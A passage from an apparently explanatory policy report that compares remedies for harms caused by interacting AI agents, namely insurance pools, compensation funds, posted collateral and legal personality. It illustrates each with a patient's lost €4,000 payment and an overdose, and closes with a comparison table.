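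American nuclear law deals with a similar problem in two layers. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all operators contribute to a common pool up to a limit. The pool gives each operator an interest in the others' safety. Providers that build on the same model could form such a pool, perhaps with the model's developer as the largest contributor.

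Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, since the insured company no longer pays for the accident directly. Insurers say they reward care with lower premiums. An insurer might give B a discount for asking about ambiguous doses and keeping full logs, but it would have to check that B did both.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims even if nobody ever identifies the company responsible. The government collects a levy from companies in an industry, whether or not they did anything wrong, and the fund pays people who meet its conditions.

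Several existing funds resemble what victims of agent chains might need. The US vaccine injury programme uses a tax on each dose to compensate people without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. In the UK, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. International oil pollution funds collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea and cover some purely financial losses, such as the lost income of fishermen who cannot fish after a spill.

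Whether Marta got her €4,000 back would therefore depend on the fund's rules. She would have to show that she lost the money and that an agent sent it to the wrong account, and she could do this with her bank statement and the pharmacy's invoice. To claim for the overdose, she would need medical evidence and proof that agents had handled the order.

A one-cent levy on 100 million orders a year would raise €1 million. That would pay for 16 injuries as serious as hers, or for 250 misdirected payments of €4,000. The money would run out quickly if one faulty model harmed patients at 1,000 pharmacies.

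A flat levy also charges careful and careless companies the same. Market-share liability has the same flaw, since B would pay 60% of the bill for 13% of the errors. The fund could charge companies with worse records more and reclaim money from a company whose fault it could prove. Both remedies again require the fund to find out which agent did what, but the victim already has her money while it investigates.

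Compensation funds can also be slow. Contested vaccine claims can take years, mainly because the parties disagree about whether the vaccine caused the illness. A fund that covered financial losses would also be open to false claims, since a customer who regretted a purchase could say that her agent had misunderstood her. The fund could require claimants to bear the first €200 of any loss, which would discourage small false claims, but some honest people would also lose money.

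### Collateral posted before the agents deal

Under another proposal, an agent's sponsor, usually its provider, deposits money before the agent may trade. If something goes wrong, the victim is paid from the deposit.

This suits the €4,000 better than any other proposal. A could deposit €4,000 when its agent makes the payment, and get it back when the pharmacy confirms the money has arrived. If the pharmacy does not confirm within two days, the deposit goes to Marta. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the payment failed. A bears the cost unless it can recover the money from B.

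A deposit for each prescription would not work for the overdose, because a company cannot set aside €60,000 every time and the injury may appear weeks after it gets the money back. A single deposit covering all of a provider's prescriptions would be cheaper, but one serious failure could empty it.

Deposits are also expensive. If A has 50,000 payments averaging €200 open at once, it must lock up €10 million. At an interest rate of 6%, that costs €600,000 a year, which favours large companies over small ones. A surety bond would reduce the problem, because a bank or insurer would guarantee the payments for a fee, so A would not have to deposit the cash. Somebody must still settle disputes, since a dishonest pharmacy could deny having received the money.

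### Making the agent a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". An agent with this status could own money and be sued, so Marta would claim against the agent itself. She would still have to prove that the agent had broken a legal duty, and the rules on purely financial loss would presumably stay the same.

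The objection to legal personality is that a provider could give its agent €100 and keep the profits. Marta would win her case against the agent but collect only €100, and the people who built it would be protected. Supporters can reply that the law could require every agent to have capital or insurance, as it does for some companies. But the capital or insurance would then be what protects Marta, and the law could require either from provider B without making its software a person. The Future of Life Institute rules out legal personality in its product liability bill for a related reason, that responsibility belongs to the companies behind the model.

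Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a more limited idea, giving agents legal duties but no property. An agent could then commit a legal wrong of its own, which would remove one obstacle to vicarious liability. Under vicarious liability, the pharmacy would pay from its own assets.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Speed of payment | What the victim must prove | Purely financial loss | Incentive to take care |
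|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Slow | Fault or a defect, and causation | Seldom, unless a contract or data protection law helps | Strong only if victims can prove their cases |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Slow | Hacking, plus the developer's missing safeguards or the operator's knowledge | Possibly, if hacking caused it | Strong against hacking, none against other errors |
| Trahan draft | Slow, but with less to argue about | Harm and causation | Depends on the final text | Strong for developers, weaker for other companies |
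| Weil's proposal | Slow, since huge awards invite appeals | Harm and causation, plus the wider danger for punitive damages | As under ordinary tort law | Strongest where a catastrophe is possible |
| Single payer, as for self-driving vehicles | Fast | That an agent's action caused the harm | Only if the law goes further than the British Act | Good if the insurer can recover from those at fault |
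| Compulsory insurance alone | As slow as the claim behind it | Same as for the claim behind it | Only if liability law covers it | Good if premiums reflect safety |
| Compensation fund | Fast for simple claims | Harm, and that an agent was involved | Yes, if the fund's rules allow it | Weak with a flat levy |
| Posted collateral | Almost immediate | That an agreed condition failed | Yes, up to the deposit | Strong, up to the deposit |
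| Legal personality | Slow | That the agent broke a duty | As under ordinary tort law | Weak unless the owners must provide assets |
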